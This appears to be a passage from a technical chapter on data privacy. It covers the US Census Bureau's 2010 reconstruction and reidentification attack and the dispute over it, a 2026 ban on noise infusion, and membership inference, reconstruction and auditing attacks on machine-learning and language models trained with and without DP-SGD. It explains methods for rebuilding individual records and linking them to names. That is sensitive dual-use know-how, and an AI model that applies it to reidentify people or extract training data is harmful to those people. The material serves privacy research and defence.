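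The publisher still has to know something about the distribution. In Bai and colleagues' method, if the publisher underestimates a, the guarantee weakens by at most the size of the underestimate. If infections outside Bob's household could change the odds by a factor of e^1.5, the hospital that planned for e^0.5 has a Pufferfish guarantee of 2 instead of 1. The hospital could not discover this from the noisy counts alone, because the error is in its assumptions about how the disease spreads.

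## The United States census: a full-scale attack and the dispute over it

The US Census Bureau can check an attack on its own statistics better than any outsider because it holds the confidential answers behind them. Some years after the 2010 census, its researchers tried to reconstruct those answers from the published tables and then attach names to them. Gadotti and colleagues know of no other successful linear reconstruction attack on a real set of tables that the publisher chose in advance. The results led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census, and critics have disputed those results ever since.

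### Rebuilding 309 million records

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them about single blocks. A block is the smallest area in the census and can have just one resident. Before compiling the tables, the Bureau swapped some households with similar ones in other blocks, and it was more likely to swap households that stood out. It considered this enough protection for tables but applied stricter rules to record-level data from the same swapped file. It released only a 10% sample of those records and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

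In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) showed that anyone can reconstruct records from the tables. They used 34 tables that count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity, either by block or by tract, a larger area of about 4,000 people. Each count is a sum over unknown records, so the tables form a system of equations whose unknowns are whole numbers. For each area, they used commercial optimisation software to find a set of records that reproduces every count, and kept the first one it found.

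One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that none of them was Hispanic, four were White and twelve were Black. One table lists a single man aged 67 to 69, and a table of only the White residents also lists one man of that age, so he must be White and non-Hispanic. Similar steps determine the other 15 records, and only one set of 16 records fits all the tables.

The block tables list ages by single year up to 21 and in wider groups after that, for 38 age groups in all. Two of the tables give the exact number of males and females in each group, so the software only has to work out race and ethnicity.

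Muralidhar (2022) objects in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that the Bureau tested only one. Abowd and colleagues reply by calculating, for each block, the largest share of records on which two reconstructions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero for sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file.

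There can still be many solutions. If 20 adults each belong to a five-year age group, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign their exact ages, before the tract tables rule some out. These assignments differ only in exact ages. An adversary can also find out which blocks have a single solution by running the Bureau's check, which needs only public data.

The researchers then compared the reconstruction with the confidential responses from before the swapping. The two matched on 91.9% of records when ages were grouped, but on only 46.6% when ages had to be exact.

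### Putative and confirmed matches

The reconstructed records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues next ran linkage attacks with two outside files, using block, sex and age as the quasi-identifiers. The first file combined names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four commercial providers between 2009 and 2011. The second came from the census responses, without race and ethnicity, and represents an adversary with excellent data. Neither adversary initially knows anyone's race or ethnicity, so both know much less than the informed adversary.

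If a person in the outside file has the same block, sex and age as a reconstructed record, the attack assigns that record's race and ethnicity to the person. This is a putative re-identification. It is confirmed if the person's confidential response has the same block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Both steps accept a matching age group when exact ages differ. Precision is the share of putative re-identifications that are confirmed.

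| Outside file | People in the file | Putative matches | Confirmed matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial data | 286.7 million | 166.1 million (57.9%) | 68.5 million (23.9%) | 41.2% |
| Census-quality data | 276.0 million | 267.8 million (97.0%) | 208.5 million (75.5%) | 77.9% |

The commercial data were often wrong or out of date. Only 37% of the people in that file had the same block, sex and age group in the census. An adversary using it would have 166 million apparent matches, most of them false, and no confidential census file to check them against.

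### How well guessing works

A large number of confirmed matches can be misleading because many people are easy to guess. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) criticised the Bureau for not comparing its results with those expected by chance. In the version of the experiment they examined, 46.5% of reconstructed records matched someone on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

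Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages. A random combination of age and sex matched someone in a block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Together, these figures imply that guessing would match on all characteristics 40.9% of the time, not far below the Bureau's rate.

Their simulation counts a guess as correct if anyone in the block fits it, so a single resident can match many guesses. Abowd and colleagues let each real record match only once. Random guessing also does much worse relative to the Bureau's attack in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses got age and sex right 2.6% of the time, while the attack got age, sex, race and ethnicity right just over 20% of the time.

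Ruggles and Van Riper suggest that most of the Bureau's errors in these blocks come from guessing an exact age within a five-year group. They add that anyone can rearrange one set of published tables almost perfectly into individual records with age groups. The two sides therefore largely agree that the tables reveal approximate records, but disagree about whether this threatens anyone.

Ruggles and Van Riper also cite an early Bureau test in which swapping half of all households barely reduced the match rate, as one would expect if most matches happened by chance. The later results don't fit that explanation. When Abowd and colleagues increased swapping from 5% to 50% of households, the share of reconstructed records that agreed with the true ones fell from 91% to 63%.

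Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, used data that the Bureau had already protected with its new system to guess that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity in their block. This guess requires knowing only a person's address, and it achieved 75% precision for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack on the old tables, as reported in 2021, achieved the same precision for 85% of people and also required their age and sex. Francis concludes that either the Bureau accepts such inferences, in which case its attack measured the wrong thing, or the new system fails to prevent them.

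The 2023 figures support the critics on the overall rates. With the commercial file, always guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the reconstruction. With the census-quality file, guessing was right 76.6% of the time and the reconstruction 77.9%. The 68 million confirmed matches therefore do not show that confidentiality was breached 68 million times.

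### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues reply that the overall rate combines inferences that depend on a person's own record with inferences that don't. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identified as White alone in 2020, so an adversary can guess a resident's race even if that resident never filled in the form. Differential privacy allows inferences of this kind. The right baseline is what the adversary could infer from the same tables computed without the target's record.

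On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" every time is right for 90% of the residents but wrong about the Asian resident. If the tables had left that person out, they would show only nine White residents. An adversary who correctly infers the person's race from the tables has therefore probably learned it from that person's response.

Recalculating the census without each resident in turn would take far too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues approximate the baseline with two ways of guessing. One is to always guess the most common combination of race and ethnicity in the block, and the other is to guess at random in proportion to how common each combination is. They then look at the people whose race and ethnicity should be hardest to guess by either method. These people do not have the most common combination in their block, share their sex and age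 group with no one else there, and live in a block with only one possible reconstruction.

| Method | Precision for everyone, commercial file | Precision for everyone, census-quality file | Precision for the most exposed, commercial file | Precision for the most exposed, census-quality file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
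| Guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

This is strong evidence that the tables leaked individual responses, a leak that averages over the whole population had hidden. The problem also extends beyond the most exposed group. Nearly 24 million people who differed from the most common combination lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents, and the reconstruction's precision for them was above 50%, at least 32 percentage points better than guessing in proportion.

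The paper's abstract refers to 3.4 million exposed people and 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the size of the whole group. With the census-quality file, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. Swapping left the other 1 million or so without a matching record, so it protected more than a quarter of the people who most needed protection.

The 95.4% figure for the commercial file covers only people whom the file placed in the correct block. An outsider couldn't tell which people those were, so their confidence in any one match should be lower.

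The baseline is also too low for some people. The adversary has everyone's name, and names carry information about ethnicity, but neither guesser uses them. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the comparison is still fair because their attack doesn't use names either. They also write that the inferences would be impossible if the person had not taken part in the census, which is too strong a claim for someone who lives with relatives. If an Asian family of four lives in a mostly White block, an adversary can link the other three to their records and infer the fourth person's race from theirs, much as with Bob's household.

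### Ranking records by confidence

Ruggles and Van Riper argued that an intruder could not tell which reconstructed records were right. In blocks with only one solution, however, the intruder can tell. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for ranking reconstructed records by how likely they are to be right, which works even when many solutions exist.

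Their method starts with a random dataset and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. It repeats this many times with fresh randomness, then ranks records by how often they appear in the results. A record that is in nearly every dataset that fits the published statistics should appear often. The ranking would be exactly right if each run were a random draw from all the datasets that fit, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Dick and colleagues have no proof that the runs behave like this, and rely on experiments to show that the ranking works.

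They tested the method on one tract from each state and on 300 blocks, using an ordinary desktop computer. The real records are confidential, so they checked their results against artificial census records released by the Bureau. When they ignored which block people lived in, over 90% of the top-ranked records matched records in this artificial data, even when they counted half as many top-ranked records as there were distinct records in the tract.

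Dick and colleagues also compared the attack with increasingly well-informed guesses, based on records from the whole country, the state, the county and finally the tract itself. For the tract baseline, they split the tract's records at random, attacked one half and based the guesses on the other. The attack beat every baseline except this one when it started from random data. It beat this one too when it started from the half used for the guesses. An adversary with good side information therefore still gained from the published statistics.

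*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) reran these experiments with the same code and disputes that the ranking is a threat. A high rank means only that somebody in the area probably has those characteristics. In a tract of 4,000 people, knowing that at least one 40-year-old White woman lives there reveals little about any particular woman. The ranking is more worrying for rare records, which an adversary could link to a name, but the overall match rate doesn't distinguish rare records from common ones.

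### The system used in 2020

The Bureau's differentially private system, TopDown, adds random noise to counts at every geographic level. It then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and the figures for smaller areas add up to those for larger ones. It keeps some figures exact, including each state's total population, so the differential privacy guarantee covers only changes to a person's record that leave those figures the same.

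Many people who draw voting districts feared that the noise would make the data unusable. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested trial versions of the 2010 data with ε set to 4.5 and 12.2. At ε = 12.2, the population of an average voting precinct was off by about 18 people, or 1%. Most states draw congressional districts whose populations differ by at most one person, which nobody could do reliably with the noisy counts. The adjustments also made areas look less racially and politically mixed than they were. In some cases, this changed the number of districts in which minority voters formed a majority.

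After this and other feedback, the Bureau changed the adjustments and raised the total ε to 19.61 for the redistricting data. An evaluation of the final settings, *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2023), was much more favourable. It found that TopDown's errors were about as large as those from swapping, and generally no larger than other census errors, such as those from failing to count people. But the errors could be large relative to the population of small places, and were larger for Hispanic and multiracial groups.

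Data users lost the exact total and voting-age population of every block, which swapping had preserved. Francis compared the old and new counts of adults in each block's largest racial and ethnic group. The standard deviation of the difference was 2.8 in blocks with fewer than ten people and 4.0 in the largest blocks. An error of 3 hardly matters in a block of 1,000 people but can make the count for a block of eight useless.

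Abowd and colleagues also ran their attack on 2010 data protected in other ways. The table shows the results for the same 3.4 million most exposed people when the attack uses the census-quality file.

| Protection | Putative matches | Confirmed matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2010 tables | 2,418,000 | 2,301,000 | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 3,194,000 | 3,111,000 | 97.4% |
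| Swapping 50% of households | 2,014,000 | 1,568,000 | 77.9% |
| TopDown, 2020 settings | 671,000 | 147,000 | 21.8% |

TopDown reduced the attack's accuracy to about that of guessing in proportion, which was right 20.2% of the time. Swapping half of all households protected these people far less than TopDown did and made most statistics much less accurate. Swapping 5% of households did worse than the original tables because it did not focus on unusual households or small blocks.

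The formal guarantee adds little to this result. At ε = 19.61, one person's record could change an adversary's odds by a factor of more than 300 million, and later tables about the same people increase the total ε. The main evidence that the 2020 data are safe is that this attack fails, and differential privacy was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary. Still, anyone can calculate the guarantee's limit on total leakage, whereas the Bureau kept its swapping rates secret.

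### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, prohibited this approach. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, applies to all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It forbids "noise infusion", which it defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. Agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or using ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat the product's accuracy or usability.

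The order gives little explanation. It makes accurate and objective information a primary goal, says the department will balance this against confidentiality and relevance, and declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies. A reasonable argument for emphasizing accuracy is that a range containing the true number is at least correct, while a noisy count looks more precise than it is.

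Some supporters have a different aim. Dwork and her co-authors quote the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, as complaining that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. This is a poor argument for changing how the Bureau publishes statistics, because federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify an individual's answers.

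Dwork and her co-authors accuse the department of putting political interest ahead of scientific merit and bypassing legally required procedures. They say the order bans much more than differential privacy, including the swapping that the Bureau had used since 1990 and the noise it had added to its Quarterly Workforce Indicators since 2002. The order doesn't mention swapping by name, but it permits only coarsening and suppression. Their brewery example shows that coarse totals can still reveal individual values when the totals overlap.

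The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either far less useful or unsafe. The order leaves the confidentiality laws in force, so the agencies have the same obligations but fewer ways to meet them. Desfontaines also says the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

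The Bureau's own tests support that argument. Abowd and colleagues applied the suppression rules from the 1980 census to the 2010 redistricting tables and found that the rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the tables for individual blocks. States need those tables because they build new districts out of blocks. Even removing that many tables would not guarantee protection against reconstruction.

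Rounding can be less accurate than adding noise. Rounding a count to the nearest ten causes an average error of about 2.5, compared with 1 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. The reconstruction theorem also applies to rounded counts.

The order has already disrupted publication. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing from an association of public data users, reports that as of August 2026 the one-year data from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey, were delayed indefinitely. APDU expects the order to start affecting the five-year data in 2026. The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but will now review and dramatically restructure its plans for that census's data products. According to APDU, officials have also cited the order as a reason not to collect some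 demographic information in 2030.

Small places are likely to lose the most. Kansas has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and APDU warns that even county figures may be hard to publish for places that small. It adds that some critics of the 2020 system also have serious concerns about the order.

### What a publisher can learn by attacking itself

A publisher can compare every guess with the truth, which outside researchers usually can't do. This is how the Bureau found that its attack was no better than guessing for most people and very accurate for a minority. Outsiders can repeat the reconstruction, since it uses only public tables and Abowd and colleagues released the code, but they would need the confidential responses to repeat the count of confirmed matches.

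A successful attack also shows only the minimum that a release leaks. The researchers used 34 tables out of 180 sets and did not try to rebuild households or undo the swapping. A better attack might expose more people and might also work better against TopDown.

The experiment can't show how likely anyone is to carry out such an attack. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the census, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is some evidence that the practical risk has been low, although an adversary who succeeded would have little reason to announce it. Desfontaines says demographers have admitted that rebuilding records from census tables was common practice, and calls it an open secret that political operatives did so to draw favourable districts. Rebuilding records is the harder half of the attack,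 though an attacker must still link the records to names.

Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to this trouble for information that is often available from voter registration or property records. They have a point about race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues respond that the census tables also contain information about same-sex couples, adopted children and older people living alone. They outline how to add family relationships to the attack but did not run that version, so the measured success rates apply only to race and ethnicity.

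## Experiments on trained models with adversaries of differing knowledge

Researchers who attack machine-learning models often train the models themselves, so they can check every guess, as the Census Bureau can. They can also repeat an attack thousands of times and vary what the adversary knows.

### Comparing models with and without one record

Training adjusts a model until it predicts its training examples well, so its error on an example, called the loss, is usually smaller for training examples than for similar ones it has never seen. A low loss alone is weak evidence that an example was in the training set, because some examples are easy for any model.

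Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against trained models in 2017. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, their adversary trains "shadow models" that imitate the target, some with a given record and some without it, and learns how the outputs differ. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is a later, stronger version.

Suppose the hospital publishes a neural network that predicts diabetes, and an adversary who has Farid's record wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. The adversary gathers similar records, trains 64 networks with Farid's record and 64 without it, and measures each network's loss on it. Say the losses average 0.5 with his record and 0.9 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the hospital's network has a loss of 0.5 on his record, that loss is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely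 if the record was in the training data as if it wasn't. Differentially private training at ε = 1 and δ = 0 would keep this factor below 2.8.

Researchers often summarize the success of such attacks with the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Like the census averages, the AUC can hide the people most at risk. An attack that identified ten of the hospital's 1,000 patients with certainty and guessed randomly about everyone else would have an AUC of only 0.505.

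An attack with a respectable AUC can also produce many false positives. In a town of 100,000 people that includes the 1,000 patients, an attack that finds half the patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else produces 500 correct matches and 9,900 false ones. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at 1% or less and report the true positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds. Random guessing would find 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

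### Language models that see a text once

Before 2025, the evidence on large language models was confusing. Some attacks reported AUCs of around 0.8, but the members in their tests came from before the model's training cutoff and the non-members from after it. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that classifiers with no access to the model could beat the published attacks on several such benchmarks, because older and newer texts differ in topic and style. Nobody had tried the strongest attacks at a realistic scale, because every comparison model requires another training run.

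In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 comparison models in each of their main attacks. When the target model was trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, as is common in large training runs, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable.

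Repeating the training text made more difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over all the text and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.797 after ten passes.

Identifying a text as a member of the training set is also much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training set of a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, an adversary would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of obtaining those 50 tokens.

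Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave their adversary knowledge much closer to the informed adversary's. They worked with OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and their order. They repeated the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage but replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with documents of their own. They chose these documents by coin toss, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. For comparison they used the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data apart from the replaced chunks.

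The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model. Training on a document once raised the probability of its tokens by about 2% on average. The attack's AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false positive rate it found only 3.8% of members. If one candidate in 100 were a member, about 96% of the documents it flagged would be false alarms.

A better statistic raised the share of members found to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised it to 31.4%. Separate thresholds help because training on some scientific papers makes a model better at predicting others. This effect improved the model's predictions of papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted by more than insertion improved its predictions of the inserted papers. The researchers had not planned either refinement, so the higher figures need confirmation.

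No real adversary would have such an exact comparison model. A comparison model trained on the same data in a different order still gave 92% of the exact model's AUC advantage over chance. Without a comparison model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

Evidence that a model trained on a document gets stronger when the document appears repeatedly in the training data. For scientific papers, the attack began to find most members somewhere between four and eight exposures. An adversary can also combine evidence across documents. With 13 matched pairs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on a collection, at a 5% false positive rate. The adversary needs comparable documents that they know were not in the training data, and these may be hard to find.

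### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune an existing model, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Fine-tuning can expose individual texts much more than the original training does, and the adversary may be able to download the original model for comparison.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) exploits this by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each token. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 66.3% of members for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and 46.7% for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on news. The adversary trains nothing and runs each model once per text.

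Results vary widely, though. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets and, at the same 1% false positive rate, a true positive rate of 19.8% on one of them. Attacks without a comparison model had AUCs of around 0.6, so the paper concludes that a comparison model is essential.

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) shows that an attack with a specially fine-tuned comparison model doesn't always beat one without. Against a Llama model with three billion parameters, an attack with such a comparison model found 41.2% of members in a set of news articles but only 1.0% in a healthcare dataset, no better than chance. In a set of medical instructions it found 14.2%, while Min-K%, a simple attack that uses only a text's least expected tokens and no comparison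 model, found 41.2%. A hospital therefore can't infer its own risk from an attack's success on someone else's text.

### Rebuilding the one unknown record

In membership inference, the adversary only has to decide whether a record was in the training data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies a harder task, in which an adversary who has the released model, the training algorithm and all the training records but one tries to reconstruct the missing record.

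For a logistic regression, this takes only arithmetic. A patient's error is the predicted probability of diabetes minus the true value, which is 0 or 1. In a plain regression fitted exactly, the errors add up to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the patient's age or any other attribute in the model.

Suppose the adversary calculates the errors of the other 999 patients and finds that they add up to 0.6. Farid's error must then be −0.6. A negative error means the true value is 1, so Farid has diabetes and the model gave him a probability of 0.4. If the other patients' errors, each multiplied by that patient's age, add up to 39.6, Farid's age is 39.6/0.6 = 66. The adversary can recover every other attribute in the same way. The attack works equally well on a model that has not overfitted, meaning one that predicts new patients as accurately as those in its training data.

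Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained one network to attack another. Their adversary trains thousands of models, each on the known records plus a different stand-in for the missing one. It then trains a separate network to reconstruct the stand-in from a model's weights, and applies that network to the released model to reconstruct the missing record.

Experiments on image classifiers measured the average squared difference between the pixels of the real and rebuilt images. The baseline was the most similar image the adversary already had.

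| What the adversary has | Error on handwritten digits (MNIST) | Error on small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: most similar known image | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| The model's weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Only the model's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| The model's weights, but not its starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The photograph classifier had only about 55,000 parameters, so the experiment is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it works on large models. Increasing the number of photographs the adversary knew did not protect the missing one. The error was 0.0039 when the adversary knew 50,000 others.

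Hiding the random starting weights stopped the attack, even with five million comparison models trained for the digits. An organisation that fine-tunes a public model gives up this protection, because anyone can download the starting weights. If training involves no randomness, an informed adversary who only wants to know which of two records the organisation used can train a model with each and see which one matches the organisation's model.

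### Training with clipping and noise

The standard method of private training is a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that deliberately adds randomness. SGD trains a model in many small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that example. It then adjusts the weights according to the average gradient.

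Differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, first clips each gradient so that its length is at most a chosen limit C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate:

new weights = old weights − (η/b) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise),

where b is the batch size and η sets the size of the step. Clipping limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size.

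The last part is accounting for the total privacy loss, since every step leaks a little and training may take thousands of steps. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, report that simple composition gives an accurate neural network an ε far above 10,000. The moments accountant, a more careful method by Martín Abadi and colleagues, can give a proven bound below 10 for the same training. It uses the fact that each example takes part in only some randomly chosen steps, and it tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of adding up worst cases.

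This analysis assumes an adversary who sees the model after every step, although most organisations release only the final one. Nasr and colleagues explain that nobody knows how to prove a better guarantee for deep networks by assuming that the intermediate models stay secret.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026), the worst-case adversary sees the noisy update at each step and knows the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients. The adversary can subtract that sum, which leaves either only noise or Farid's clipped gradient plus noise. The same subtraction exposed Farid in the logistic regression, where there was no noise.

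In the worst case, Farid's gradient has the full length C. The adversary measures each result along the direction of that gradient, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The measured value follows a bell curve centred on 1/σ if the batch contains Farid and on 0 if it doesn't. One pass over the data has M batches, and Farid is in exactly one of them, but the adversary doesn't know which. The largest of M pure noise values is usually below √(2 ln M), so the adversary can check whether any value is above that threshold. If 1/σ is larger than the threshold, the value for Farid's batch exceeds it more than half the time.

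Ertan and van Dijk conclude that a publisher must either set the noise to σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or accept a substantial leak. For M = 1,000 batches, the threshold is σ = 0.27. Below it, an adversary who starts from even odds can tell whether Farid's record is in the data at least 72% of the time. Even a million batches lower the threshold only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already made the models considerably less accurate.

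The theorem doesn't rule out useful private training. For a single pass, the leak it describes only forces ε to be at least about 1, which many publishers would accept. But real training usually takes many passes, for which Ertan and van Dijk report ε well above 10. They attribute the limit to the assumed adversary rather than the algorithm. They also point out that most software shuffles the data into batches but calculates ε as if it had sampled each batch independently, a method with a stronger provable guarantee.

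### Six adversaries and one training method

Nasr and colleagues measured how much each of the assumed adversary's powers matters. In each trial, the adversary proposes two training sets that differ in one example, the researchers train a model on one of them with DP-SGD, and the adversary guesses which one it was. They ran most experiments 1,000 times.

The definition of differential privacy converts the results into a lower bound on ε. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the adversary to answer "included". The definition then requires that

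true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ,

and therefore that

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate].

This calculation is a privacy audit, and it works with any attack. Auditors usually choose membership inference because limiting the informed adversary's success at this attack is equivalent to satisfying differential privacy, as Kulynych and colleagues explain.

The weakest adversary sees only the finished model's outputs. In a test on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 4 and δ of 10⁻⁵, this adversary's attack had a true positive rate of 0.017 and a false positive rate of 0.002. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, so the best estimate of the lower bound on ε is ln 8.5, or about 2.1.

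That estimate rests on only 17 correct detections and 2 false alarms, in 1,000 trials of each kind. Under 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals, the true positive rate could be as low as 0.0099 and the false positive rate as high as 0.0072. The bound then falls to ln(0.0099/0.0072), or about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that Nasr and colleagues report. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore comes from the small number of trials. Even an adversary who was right in every trial could not have established an ε above 5.6.

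The other adversaries have progressively more power. These are examples of what they achieved:

| What the adversary can do | Claimed ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| See outputs of the final model | 4 | 0.31 |
| Plant one malicious example and see every intermediate model | 2 | 0.25 |
| Change the planted example at every step | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a malicious gradient directly | 1 | 0.3 |
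| Also construct the rest of the dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

The sixth adversary, which is not in the table, plants one malicious example but doesn't see the intermediate models. It did better than the adversary who plants nothing. Seeing every intermediate model, which looks like the least realistic assumption in the proof, added only a little until the adversary could also change the data during training.

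The strongest adversary reached a measured ε of 3.6, close to the proven limit of 4. An ε of 4 allows one example to change the odds by a factor of up to 55, and 3.6 corresponds to a factor of 37. This adversary built a dataset that the untrained model already labelled perfectly and set the learning rate to zero, so that other examples would not interfere. Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the guarantee has to cover it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no proof can lower ε much for DP-SGD unless it assumes a weaker adversary.

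Some real attackers have the powers in the fourth row. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending gradients to a server, so a malicious participant can insert a gradient and watch the model change. A member of the public who uses a finished model is closer to the adversary with access only to outputs.

### Audits that need one training run

Repeating the training 1,000 times is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large model. Thomas Steinke and colleagues therefore devised an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor creates many artificial examples, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included.

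At ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess can be right at most 73% of the time. If an auditor guessed 100 canaries and got 90 right, the claim of ε = 1 would almost certainly be false, since the chance of getting at least 90 right under that claim is less than one in 10,000. Audits like this can also expose programming errors in supposedly private software.

Steinke's method reduces the evidence about each canary to a yes or no, while *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of it. The auditor sees every noisy update, measures how far it points in the direction of a canary's gradient, and adds up these measurements over the whole training run. The totals form one bell curve for the canaries included in training and another for those left out, and the auditor calculates ε from the distance between the curves and their widths.

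On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with about 3.3 from Steinke's method and about 4.7 from a later method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues. The new bound depends on the totals following bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the totals nearly do, under assumptions about the gradients that the researchers partly check by experiment. If the bound is right, an adversary who can insert gradients and see the updates comes close to the limit set by the claimed ε without having to construct an unusual dataset.

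Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, also report bounds that match the claimed guarantees for various private algorithms. These include algorithms with δ above zero, for which they say no earlier one-run audit had produced matching bounds.

### Failed attacks

Reconstruction attacks fail against models trained with DP-SGD even at values of ε that would give almost no protection against worst-case membership inference. Balle and colleagues found that even a large ε stopped their attack on the digit classifiers, with negligible loss of accuracy. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) reports that values of ε from 100 to a billion have stopped the best reconstruction attacks on models trained with DP-SGD.

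One explanation is that rebuilding a whole image is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question. An adversary with little idea what the image looks like needs far more information than the model leaks. Swanberg and colleagues use this reasoning to prove upper limits on the success of such attacks, including the extraction of secrets from language models.

The other explanation is that the attacks are weak, and several have improved quickly. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) raised the lower bounds from Steinke's audit by up to three times by changing only the attack. Banaei and colleagues found eight times as many members in the same model by changing the statistic and the thresholds. An organisation that tested its model with the earlier version of either attack would have seriously underestimated the leak.

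An audit can therefore disprove a claimed ε but never confirm it. Nasr and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded, which let them show that the proven limit for DP-SGD is nearly exact. The result of their weakest attack doesn't show how much an adversary with a better attack could learn from the same outputs.

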